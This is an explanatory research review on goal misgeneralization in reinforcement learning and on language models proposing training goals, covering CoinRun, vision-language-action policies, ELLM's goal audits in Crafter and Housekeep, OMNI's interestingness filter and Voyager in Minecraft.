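# Coverage and Bias in Training Goals Proposed by Language Models

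## What are proxy goals, and why might training on many goals remove them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that reflects how well it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The resulting rule, which maps each observation to an action, is its *policy*. For example, a household robot in a kitchen might observe through cameras, act by moving its arms, and receive a reward of 1 whenever a cup ends up in the sink. After many thousands of attempts, the robot has a policy for putting cups in sinks, but not for other tasks.

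A *goal-conditioned policy* is more flexible because it takes a stated goal as a second input. The same robot at the same counter can put a cup in the sink if given the goal "put the cup in the sink", or wipe the counter if given the goal "wipe the counter". In the usual notation, π(a | o, g) is the probability that the agent takes action a given observation o and goal g. To train such a policy, designers need a *goal set*, which specifies the goals the agent practises and how often each one comes up. They also need a *success checker*, which is the rule, program or model that determines whether the agent achieved a goal, and therefore the reward.

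Suppose the robot is trying to put the cup in the sink but drops it on a tray. In *hindsight relabelling*, the designers keep the recording and change its description to match what happened, "put the cup on the tray", so the failed attempt becomes a correct example of a different goal. A *counterfactual label* is an instruction for something the robot could have done in the recorded scene but did not, such as "pick up the sponge" when a sponge lay beside the cup. This label must be paired with new actions that carry out the instruction, since the recording contains none.

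The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue in a given situation. Reward gives evidence about that goal only in the situations that training includes. If the cups are the only white things in the training kitchen, and all of them are white, then "put cups in the sink" and "put white things in the sink" earn the same reward. The second is a *proxy goal*, meaning one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour in some new situations, such as a kitchen with a white telephone. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. This competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure and can make it more harmful. A robot that puts the telephone in the sink does damage even though the reward was written correctly, whereas one that freezes when it sees the telephone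 is only useless.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and obstacles stand between them. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

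Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The team then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had always coincided in training, and the agents had learned to move right.

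In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable to narrow down the proxy. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so its behaviour did not fit a goal of touching the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had produced different proxies in the critic and in the part of the network that chooses actions.

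Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on the team's earlier write-up, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, read the plot as showing a threefold drop at 2%. Because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, the paper also includes a baseline based on how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end misgeneralized less often than this baseline, so the coin slightly influenced their behavior.

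The 2% figure is for CoinRun, and the amount of correction an agent needs varies from case to case. In the *coinrun videos* that accompany a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to seek the coin anywhere after training with it scattered over only the right-hand fifth of the level. A maze agent in experiments by Langosco and colleagues needed more variation. It had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always lay, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that with ordinary training, corrective levels had to make up about 10% of the total in two small grid worlds and about 1% in a third.

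It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 training histories across more than 250 test environments and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Designers therefore cannot count on knowing beforehand which proxies their training tasks need to rule out.

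### The argument for many goals

The CoinRun agent had a single goal, which nobody stated. Suppose designers give a robot thousands of different goals in the same kitchen. A robot that always reaches for the cup fails when the instruction names the sponge, and one that always moves right fails when the object it needs is on the left. If N instructions are equally likely, and no single course of behaviour satisfies two of them, a policy that ignores the instruction succeeds at most 1/N of the time. To do better, the agent must use the instruction. The words of the instructions also recur in new combinations (fetch the cup, wash the cup, put the spoon in the cup), so the simplest policy that satisfies all of them may well be one in which "cup" refers to cups.

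Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give the information-theoretic version. Write v for what the camera shows, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much the action depends on the instruction once the scene is known. The right side, which is the upper limit on the left, measures how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. If every scene comes with one task, the right side is about zero, and a model can fit the training data without using the instruction. If a scene has a thousand equally likely goals, the limit rises to about ten bits.

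Lian and colleagues tested this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the same reasoning applies. The researchers trained one without the instructions and evaluated it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the three parts of LIBERO where each scene corresponds to one task, the model succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts, not far from a normal model. In the part where ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, almost exactly the 1/N limit, compared with 97.4% for a model given the instruction.

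In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) took policies trained with instructions throughout, kept the scene the same, and replaced the instruction with one for a different task. In the ten-goal scene, the policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes whose layout revealed the task, it did so 0% to 1% of the time and kept performing the old task. This is good evidence that many goals in shared surroundings force attention to the instruction.

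The same experiments show that the effect can be local. Xie and Alanwar tested a single policy trained on both kinds of scene. It followed the swapped instruction in the first kind and ignored it in the second, so the habit of heeding instructions did not carry over. The outcome also depends on the training recipe. A second policy, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of attempts in the layout-predictable scenes, performed the old task in 30%, and completed neither in the remaining 42%. Visual variety alone does not help much either. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions on two large and varied collections of robot recordings. It fitted the recorded actions nearly as well as a model that had the instructions, but failed almost every task in a new simulated environment.

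However, a policy does not always use an available shortcut. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square into every training image of the ten-goal scene, with one colour for each task, so the policy could have identified the task from the square. It still followed the written instruction almost as often as a policy trained without squares (92% against 93%), apparently because the language pathway already fitted the data.

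### Variety and distinguishing tasks

Designers want the agent to attend to the instruction and to attach the right meaning to it. Training on many goals does not guarantee the second. A *distinguishing task* is a training task in which the intended goal and a given proxy require different behaviour. A very large and varied goal set can still contain no distinguishing task for a particular proxy. The 100,000 levels of CoinRun differed in their terrain, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was at the right-hand end in every one. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

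Return to the kitchen, and suppose that the robot trains on ten thousand instructions: bring the red cup, wash the red cup, stack the plates, fold the towel. In every scene the red cup happens to stand on the left of the shelf. The robot cannot ignore its instructions, since "bring the red cup" and "fold the towel" require quite different movements. But it can satisfy every request about the red cup by treating those words as the name of a place. Ten thousand more instructions about plates and towels would leave this proxy untouched. A few scenes with the red cup on the right and a blue one on the left would expose it, provided that the success checker rewards the robot for bringing the right cup. Rewording the instructions would not, because the fault lies in how the scenes are arranged. (A goal such as "move the red cup to the right, then fetch it" would work, since the robot then has to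 rearrange the scene itself.)

A task that distinguishes the intended goal from one proxy may not distinguish it from another. The scenes with the red cup on the right rule out "go to the left", but if the red cup is also the only cup with a handle, they don't rule out "fetch the thing with a handle". The formal conditions for separating a proxy from the intended goal build on this point.

Real policies show much the same fault as the imaginary robot. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object, leaving the instruction unchanged. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. In a second test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named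 a different object. Three models still went to the location of the scene's original task. π0.5 and two related models did respond to the new instruction, as the argument for many goals predicts, but they mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training. They had learned to associate the object's name with a location rather than with the object itself.

The problem does not show up in familiar scenes. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action inside π0.5, leaving only the route that passes through the image. On a stricter count, reaches to moved objects rose from 29 to 64 out of 200. In the original scenes, the policy with the same block still succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead to the same spot, so a test there cannot show whether a policy looks for the object or remembers where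 it was.

### Why designers turn to language models

Someone has to write all these goals, and defining rewards by hand takes significant engineering effort in all but the simplest cases (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023, *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*). A list written by a few people will also tend to be limited to the goals they happened to think of. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) write that a hand-made curriculum would have to keep pace with the agent's growing skill, which they consider impractical in an environment with a vast number of possible tasks.

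Composing goals at random is easy but wasteful. Du and colleagues used a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent chooses among 260 actions, most of them pairings of a verb with a noun. These include nonsensical actions such as "drink furnace" as well as sensible ones such as "chop tree". *OMNI* argues more generally that most randomly sampled tasks are likely to be impossible or too hard for the agent at its current stage. The rest include endless trivial variations, such as laying out the same silverware in slightly different patterns.

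A *goal proposer* is a model that suggests what an agent should practise next. Language models are natural candidates because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people do with things like trees and furnaces. Du and colleagues wanted their system ELLM, an early goal proposer, to suggest goals that were diverse, sensible, and feasible in the agent's current surroundings. None of these requirements concerns proxies. Breadth is usually measured by *coverage*, the share of a stated list of skills, objects, scenes or tasks that a goal set includes, so the result depends on what is on the list. A model may also have *blind spots*, kinds of task that it almost never proposes or errors that it almost never detects. A goal proposer for the kitchen could cover every skill on its designers' list and still never suggest a task in which the red cup is out of its usual place.

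## Which goals did the language model in ELLM suggest, and which did it miss?

ELLM (short for "Exploring with LLMs") trains an agent without any reward from the game itself, rewarding it only for doing something that a language model has just suggested. Du and colleagues meant this as *pretraining*, in which the agent learns generally useful skills before anyone gives it a particular task. In Crafter, their goal proposer was Codex, a 2021 OpenAI language model (not the later coding agent of the same name). Codex was retired long ago, so its results are of historical interest, but later systems still build on ELLM's design.

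### From caption to reward

At each step, a program, the state captioner, turns what the agent sees into text. The caption lists the kinds of object in view, the object the agent faces, the agent's inventory, and any problem such as hunger. The prompt to Codex contains two sample scenes with answers, followed by this caption. It also lists the verbs the game accepts, but not the nouns, and ends with "What do you do?" Codex outputs k goals, which are short phrases such as "chop tree". ELLM then removes any goal the agent has already achieved in the same episode (one play of the game). The agent acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes what it did.

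The success checker compares this description with the remaining goals. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns each phrase into a vector, E(·), so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the phrases have little in common. Write c for the transition caption and g₁, …, gₖ for the goals. The reward is

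r = maxᵢ cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if this maximum exceeds a threshold T, and r = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is facing grass, with water and a cow in view and a sapling in its inventory. Codex suggests "drink water", "chop grass", "attack cow" and "place plant". The agent drank earlier in the episode, so ELLM removes "drink water". The agent then chops grass, and the transition caption reads "chop grass". The caption matches the goal exactly, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, and the agent gets a reward of 1. If it chops grass again on the next step, ELLM has removed that goal, and the agent gets nothing unless the caption is close enough to another goal. When Du and colleagues let achieved goals stay on the list, agents learned to repeat a few easy ones.

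### What the audit counted

Du and colleagues sorted the suggested goals into four groups. Good goals, such as "chop tree", were sensible, suited the scene, and could be achieved in the game. The other groups were goals that were wrong for the context, such as making a crafting table without wood; goals that went against common sense, such as "mine grass"; and goals that were impossible under the game's rules, such as "place lava". They also sorted the goals that earned the agent a reward, and repeated the analysis with a second prompt.

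| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong for the context | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The goals that the agent practised therefore differed from the goals that Codex suggested. The agent is never rewarded for impossible goals, and seldom for goals that are wrong for the context, because it can seldom carry them out. It cannot drink water where there is none, for example. But it can be rewarded for goals that go against common sense, such as attacking a plant, because the checker only tests whether the agent tried the named action in front of the named object. With the main prompt, about a third of the rewarded goals went against common sense.

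The suggestions helped ELLM agents unlock about 6 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. Agents trained with an oracle that rewarded every sensible and feasible goal, using an exact checker, unlocked about 9, and those trained with three methods that reward only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. One of the novelty methods rewarded any new action whose object was in front of the agent, even "drink furnace", so the gap between it and ELLM is a fair measure of how much common sense helped. The gap is probably partly due to the version of the game used, which has 260 actions. The original Crafter has 17, and a single "do" action chops, drinks or attacks depending on what the agent is facing.

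### The missing pickaxe

The audit measures how many of Codex's suggestions were sound, but it does not measure how many sound goals Codex missed. Du and colleagues report that one sound goal it missed was making a wood pickaxe. In Crafter, a player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone or coal, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond. Furnaces and better tools also require stone. Ten other achievements therefore depend on the wood pickaxe, so its omission affects 11 of the game's 22 achievements. An agent could still make the pickaxe by accident, but without a reward it has no reason to do so again.

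Codex suggested "mine stone", sometimes when the agent had no pickaxe. The checker occasionally rewarded the agent anyway, for trying to mine while facing stone. Hitting a rock is only a proxy for obtaining stone. The agent needed a pickaxe to obtain it, and the pickaxe never appeared among the goals.

Du and colleagues attribute errors of this kind largely to missing knowledge of the game. The prompt also seems to have shaped the suggestions. Its two sample scenes contain seven goals, none of which uses the verb "make": eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. Codex suggested 51 distinct actions, of which 15 were good. The seven from the prompt made up 7 of those 15, and 6 of the 10 good actions that earned a reward. Codex might have proposed many of them anyway, since trees, grass and water are common in the game. Still, the 64.9% reflects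 repeated suggestions of a small set of good goals, nearly half of which the researchers had supplied in the prompt.

The second prompt tested how much the samples mattered. It had one sample scene with two goals ("eat plant" and "attack skeleton") and nine written instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. The share of good suggestions fell by almost half, to 34.1%, yet the agents did about as well in pretraining as they had with the first prompt. This is consistent with the reward rule, under which a bad goal does the agent little harm if the list also includes a useful one. The share of good suggestions is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will learn.

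Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) found something similar with later models in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*. In their Crafter experiments, 38.8% of GPT-4's goals did not fit the context, compared with 20.6% of GPT-3.5's. But GPT-4 more often suggested a goal that the agent was ready for and had not yet achieved in the episode (38.2% compared with 17.4%), and agents trained on its goals did slightly better.

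The captions ruled out some goals regardless of what Codex suggested. The state captioner names each kind of object once, without giving its number or position. One task that Du and colleagues set after pretraining was to plant two saplings in a row. They note that no ELLM agent could have practised it, because the captions cannot express a row. The same limitation matters for position-based proxies like the one in CoinRun. If every coin lay on the right, such captions would not show the pattern, so a model proposing goals from them alone would have no basis for suggesting a coin on the left.

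The captioners in these experiments read the game's internal state, which a real robot could not do. Du and colleagues therefore also trained a transition captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. With this captioner, the checker missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed every instance of chopping grass, because people had described the result of the action, collecting a sapling. False rewards were also common, especially between goals that share a word. An agent that chopped a tree would very probably also receive the reward for "chop grass", so it could not learn the difference from these rewards. The agent's performance dropped with this captioner but remained fairly good.

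### Yes-or-no goals in Housekeep

In Housekeep, a simulated robot has to put misplaced household objects where people think they belong. Du and colleagues used a program to list every pairing of an object with a place the robot had seen, and to ask a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, whether the object should go there. A pairing became a goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". Because the model judged every possible placement, the team could count the ones it wrongly rejected, which is not possible when a model makes open-ended suggestions.

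The test covered four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The model correctly rejected 87.6% to 94.0% of wrong placements. It accepted 85.7% and 87.5% of correct placements in two of the rooms, but only 66.7% and 50% in the other two. Each object has only a few correct places, so one mistaken rejection can leave the robot with no reward for learning where that object goes. ELLM beat the novelty methods during pretraining in three of the four rooms, and its lead was by far the largest in the two where the model accepted more of the correct placements.

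Some disagreements between the model and the answer key were not errors. The key came from a survey of people's opinions. The model's proposal to put a vase on the living room table did not match the key, although many households would find that normal.

### Could the agent do without its goals?

In Crafter, ELLM agents that received the list of goals as an input did not do significantly better during pretraining than agents trained without it. The comparison directly tests the idea that training on many goals makes an agent attend to what it is asked to do. Du and colleagues suggest that the agents without the list could infer the goals from context.

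The agents in the main experiments received the state caption as well as the image, and Codex had produced the goals from that same caption. ELLM also stored and reused Codex's answers, so a repeated caption would normally produce the same suggestions. By the inequality from the previous section, the agent's action can depend on the list of goals only to the extent that the list is uncertain given the agent's other observations. Little uncertainty remains here, and it arises because ELLM removes goals achieved earlier in the episode, which the current scene does not always show.

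*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives what this means for robots that learn from demonstrations. If the scene v leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction ℓ, then

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ ε.

A policy that ignores the instruction can then come within ε of the lowest training loss that a policy reading it could reach. It is also simpler, so training may well settle on it. Lian and colleagues saw this effect on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, where a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them 47.8%. ELLM agents learn from reward rather than demonstrations, so the loss bound does not apply to them directly, but similar reasoning does. If the scene already indicates what will be rewarded, reading the goal barely helps the agent earn more reward, so training gives it almost no incentive to learn what the words mean.

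ELLM's reward rule further weakens the agent's incentive to read its goals. Any goal on the list earns a reward, so an agent facing a tree can simply chop it when the list is "chop tree", "drink water" and "attack cow". It never has to pass up the tree to look for water. The 1/N limit on agents that ignore their instructions therefore does not apply, and an agent can keep earning rewards by doing the sensible thing with whatever is nearest. A modified version could draw one goal at random from the list, show it to the agent and reward only that goal. With four equally likely goals, the uncertainty about which one is rewarded would rise to two bits, and the agent would have to read its goal to resolve it.

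The agents did use the goal text to some extent. Du and colleagues used the pretrained policies to guide exploration on new Crafter tasks, and gave the goal-reading agents the sequence of subgoals for each task. On average, these agents did better than agents that had never seen goals. In Housekeep, goal-reading agents got worse each time the researchers switched from pretraining to the real task. The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving all its goals as one string, so that a change to any single goal changed the whole input. If so, the agent responded to the text but had not learned to treat the goals in it as separate requests.

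In pilot runs for *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that textual goals made little difference during the first two million steps, so they had a language model block actions that did not serve the current goals. Their schedule tightens this restriction until 40% of the way through training and lifts it by 80%. They tested it in a faster reimplementation of Crafter, where the score is a geometric average of the success rates on the 22 achievements, out of 100. After 5 million steps, permanent strict blocking did as well as the schedule (34.2 against 33.8). After 10 million, it scored 38.5, below both the schedule (43.9) and a version with no blocking (40.0). Strict blocking seems to help only for a while, perhaps because the agent also inherits the goal proposer's mistakes.

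### What became of the proposed remedies

Du and colleagues suggested four ways to deal with omissions such as the pickaxe: adding knowledge of the game to the prompt, telling the model what the agent has achieved, fine-tuning the model on data from the task, and combining ELLM with a reward for novelty.

The simplest remedy was to add knowledge. The prompt that Qi and colleagues used to generate their goal-choosing program lists all 22 achievements, including the wood pickaxe, so the language model didn't have to come up with them itself. Their agents eventually collected diamonds, the hardest achievement. They also reran ELLM with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which they consulted only every 200 steps to save time and money. This version of ELLM scored 28.4, while the same learning algorithm without a language model scored 24.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both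 got equally far along the chain of achievements. The stronger language model therefore added little in this setting, though more frequent suggestions might have helped.

In *AdaRefiner*, Zhang and Lu (2023) combined feedback with fine-tuning. A small language model receives a score for how closely the agent's recent behaviour matches the suggested goals, then writes advice for GPT-4, which picks the next goals. The researchers keep fine-tuning the small model during training. Their agents unlocked 21 of the 22 achievements, all except the diamond, and removing the small model lowered the Crafter score from 28.2 to 9.6. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 26.8 for the same method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the method does not depend on GPT-4. In an audit modelled on ELLM's, Zhang and Lu judged 83.8% of 500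 pieces of guidance reasonable, though they admit that such judgements are partly subjective. But their prompts list "make_wood_pickaxe" among the available actions, and the game itself rewards every new achievement, so we cannot tell whether feedback alone would have led the model to suggest the pickaxe.

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing that, since the Crafter prompt they print does not mention pickaxes. They give "make wood pickaxe" as an example of one of their audit categories, which suggests that the GPT models proposed it. Their agents, too, learn from the game's own reward, so they could have discovered the pickaxe without a suggestion.

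The same team also used a modified form of novelty. Their system gives a smaller reward for a goal the more often it has come up. With constant rewards, agents did slightly better at first but clearly worse later. However, shrinking the reward only changes the weights of goals that the language model has already named. The original idea was to reward unfamiliar situations directly, which could have rewarded an agent for making a pickaxe even if no one had suggested it.

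In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried that combination in unmodified Crafter, using instructions written by experts instead of a language model's suggestions and a similarity-based reward like ELLM's. The instruction reward alone scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for the plain learning algorithm and 19.7 for a novelty reward alone. Adding the novelty reward to the instructions raised the score only to 11.8. Because experts wrote the instructions, missing goals probably don't explain the low scores. Huang and colleagues blame false rewards, which did more harm than missed rewards in a separate test. A stricter checker, which rewarded each instruction only once and reduced rewards that came too often, raised the combination's score to 13.1, still well below novelty alone. A novelty reward is therefore unlikely to make up for missing goals while the checker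 keeps rewarding the agent for things it has not done.

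## Does adapting the goals to the agent's progress widen them?

ELLM's prompt described what the agent could currently see, but not what it had learned during training. Three later systems, OMNI, Voyager and OMNI-EPIC, use the agent's record of successes and failures to choose its goals, so the goals can change as the agent improves.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

Zhang and colleagues built OMNI around *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. Learning progress is zero on tasks the agent always fails and on tasks it has mastered.

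At regular intervals, OMNI tests the agent on every task. If the agent succeeds at rate t, and random actions would succeed at rate r, the rescaled success rate is

t′ = (t − r) / (1 − r).

OMNI then updates two running averages, the second of which lags behind the first:

p_recent ← 0.1 t′ + 0.9 p_recent

p_gradual ← 0.1 p_recent + 0.9 p_gradual

Learning progress is the gap between them, after a function f has stretched the differences between low success rates:

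LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1).

A gap between 10% and 20% gives a learning progress of 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% gives 0.015. Because OMNI takes the absolute value, a task that the agent is forgetting also scores highly. To get sampling weights, OMNI subtracts the mean score across tasks, divides by the standard deviation, and passes the result, z, through 1/(1 + e^−z).

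Learning progress does not distinguish a useful new skill from a trivial variation on an old one, and it measures only past improvement. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), a paper on what makes data worth learning from, argues that a self-improving system has to predict what it will learn before it uses computing power on it. OMNI asks a language model for such a prediction. It puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks and asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring given that list. It then adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate to the list and repeats the question until every task is sorted. Finally, it multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

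Here is an invented example with four tasks:

| Task | Gradual and recent success | Learning progress | Probability from learning progress alone | Model's verdict | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90%, 90% | 0 | 13.4% | Interesting | 21.2% |
| Collect 2 wood | 10%, 20% | 0.19 | 36.6% | Boring | 0.06% |
| Place table | 10%, 20% | 0.19 | 36.6% | Interesting | 57.6% |
| Collect diamond | 0%, 0% | 0 | 13.4% | Interesting | 21.2% |

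The agent makes the same learning progress on "collect 2 wood" and "place table", so choosing goals by learning progress alone would give each more than a third of the practice. After the verdict, the agent practises "collect 2 wood" in about one of every 1,700 attempts.

### What OMNI's agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which were repeats such as "collect 5 wood". They also added 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks and set the success rate on these to zero. The second test, BabyAI, is a grid world of small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, such as "go to some object, then open some door". The third test, AI2-THOR, is a realistic simulated kitchen.

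The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Test | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

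Uniform sampling did badly in Crafter largely because about 91% of its samples went to the impossible tasks. Sampling by learning progress alone avoids that waste, so it is the fairer comparison for OMNI. In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but only to eight of 1,364.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle, a fixed rule that marked down every task they considered boring. In Crafter and BabyAI, agents trained with the oracle did about as well as OMNI's, and nearly all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The language model had therefore reproduced the researchers' judgement almost perfectly. Its prompts helped, because the three worked examples for Crafter already marked repeats of a known task as boring, and the BabyAI examples did the same for recombinations of known actions. The oracle test shows that a model can apply a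 notion of boredom that researchers have demonstrated to it, which is easier than finding out which tasks an agent needs.

In the kitchen, which had no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 was given the tasks the agent could do and those it had tried without success, and proposed three new ones at a time. It also wrote the code that checked for success, as a sequence of states that the objects had to reach. For "pick up an apple, then put it down", the apple must first be held and then not be held. The code did not always match the task description. In one example that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4 proposed slicing a potato with a knife, but its code required the agent to see the potato, see the knife, and end up with a sliced potato, without checking whether the agent had used the knife.

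The researchers could not test agents on infinitely many tasks, so they tested each method only on tasks that had been sampled. This cannot reveal missing goals. If GPT-4 never proposes anything involving the kettle, the test includes no kettle task, and OMNI's score doesn't drop. Finding such gaps would require a list drawn up independently of the proposals. One could start with the prompt, which names 43 kinds of object and 11 attributes, such as "isOpen" and "isDirty", and count how many of the feasible object-attribute pairs ever appear in a goal.

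The comparison methods also drew random sequences of up to ten states, most of which were too hard for the agent. One example was to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice the bread. OMNI's better results in the kitchen are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can judge difficulty, but weak evidence that its goals are broad.

### Why a boring variation may matter

Zhang and colleagues did not test for proxies, so this possible drawback is an inference from how the filter works. "Fetch the red cup from the right" would be a distinguishing task for the robot that has learned to fetch the red cup by reaching to the left of the shelf. But a model given only the names of tasks would treat it as a minor variation on something the robot can already do. OMNI's sorting procedure makes this more likely because it starts with the tasks that the agent does best. The familiar version therefore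 goes onto the interesting list first. The robot fails the other version because of its proxy, so that version comes later and risks being labeled "boring".

The penalty is also severe. In the invented example above, the boring task received 0.06% of the practice, far below the 2% share of corrective levels that made a large difference in CoinRun.

One of OMNI's experiments shows a related failure. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to Crafter, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" were separate tasks with the same success condition. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, on the assumption that an agent able to collect wood could also gather it. But the agent had no prior knowledge of language, so "gather" was just an unfamiliar symbol to it. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. After the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent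 saw synonyms as completely different tasks, the number rose to 393.

The model had overestimated what the agent understood. It could make the same mistake about a robot that fetches red cups, by assuming that the robot knows what a red cup is. A sentence in the prompt might fix that too, but someone would first have to suspect that the robot was relying on a proxy. In the synonym experiment, the gap between OMNI and the oracle was a sign of the problem.

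The main reply to this worry is that the filter helped agents learn more tasks overall, including tasks it had rated as boring. In Crafter, subtracting the interesting tasks from the medians leaves about 68 boring tasks learned with OMNI, compared with about 46 with learning progress alone. This makes sense, since an agent that can make one iron pickaxe has most of the skills needed to make two. But "make 2 iron pickaxes" mostly repeats the same behaviour. An agent that relies on a proxy to collect one piece of wood can usually rely on it again for the second. The result shows that skills carry over to repeats, but not what happens when a variation requires the agent to do something different.

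A better reason for optimism is that the filter acts only on the list of tasks. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, and BabyAI moves its objects around. OMNI also treats "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as one task in BabyAI. The agent encounters these variations whichever tasks the language model labels boring, and they can put an object somewhere other than its usual position. In the kitchen, however, objects stay in fixed places. The simulator also automatically selects the object named in the task as the target of the agent's action if that object is in view. An agent could therefore learn "pick up the apple" as "go to this spot and press pick up", and OMNI's test would count the task as learned.

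### Voyager in Minecraft

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) use GPT-4 to choose an agent's tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. They prompt GPT-4 to propose a next task that is not too hard, with the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". The prompt lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and position, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-3.5 adds context by generating and answering questions about the situation. An agent in a desert might therefore get the task of harvesting cactus before it looks for iron.

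GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, runs it in the game, and revises it using the error messages. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task was completed. If it was, Voyager stores the program in a library so it can retrieve it for similar tasks. If four rounds of revision are not enough, Voyager moves on to another task and may return to this one later.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices of task with a random curriculum, the number of items fell by 93%, which they explain by saying that some tasks are too hard if the agent attempts them out of order. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's, in part because it could not respond to the agent's current situation. These comparisons show that the order of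 the tasks matters a great deal, but they don't measure how many worthwhile tasks GPT-4 left out.

GPT-4 sometimes proposed items that did not exist in Minecraft, such as a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate". Both follow the pattern of the game's iron and gold equipment, so they look like guesses from general knowledge of the game. Voyager can give up on an impossible goal after some wasted attempts, but it has no comparable way to make up for a sensible goal that GPT-4 never proposes, as with ELLM's missing pickaxe.

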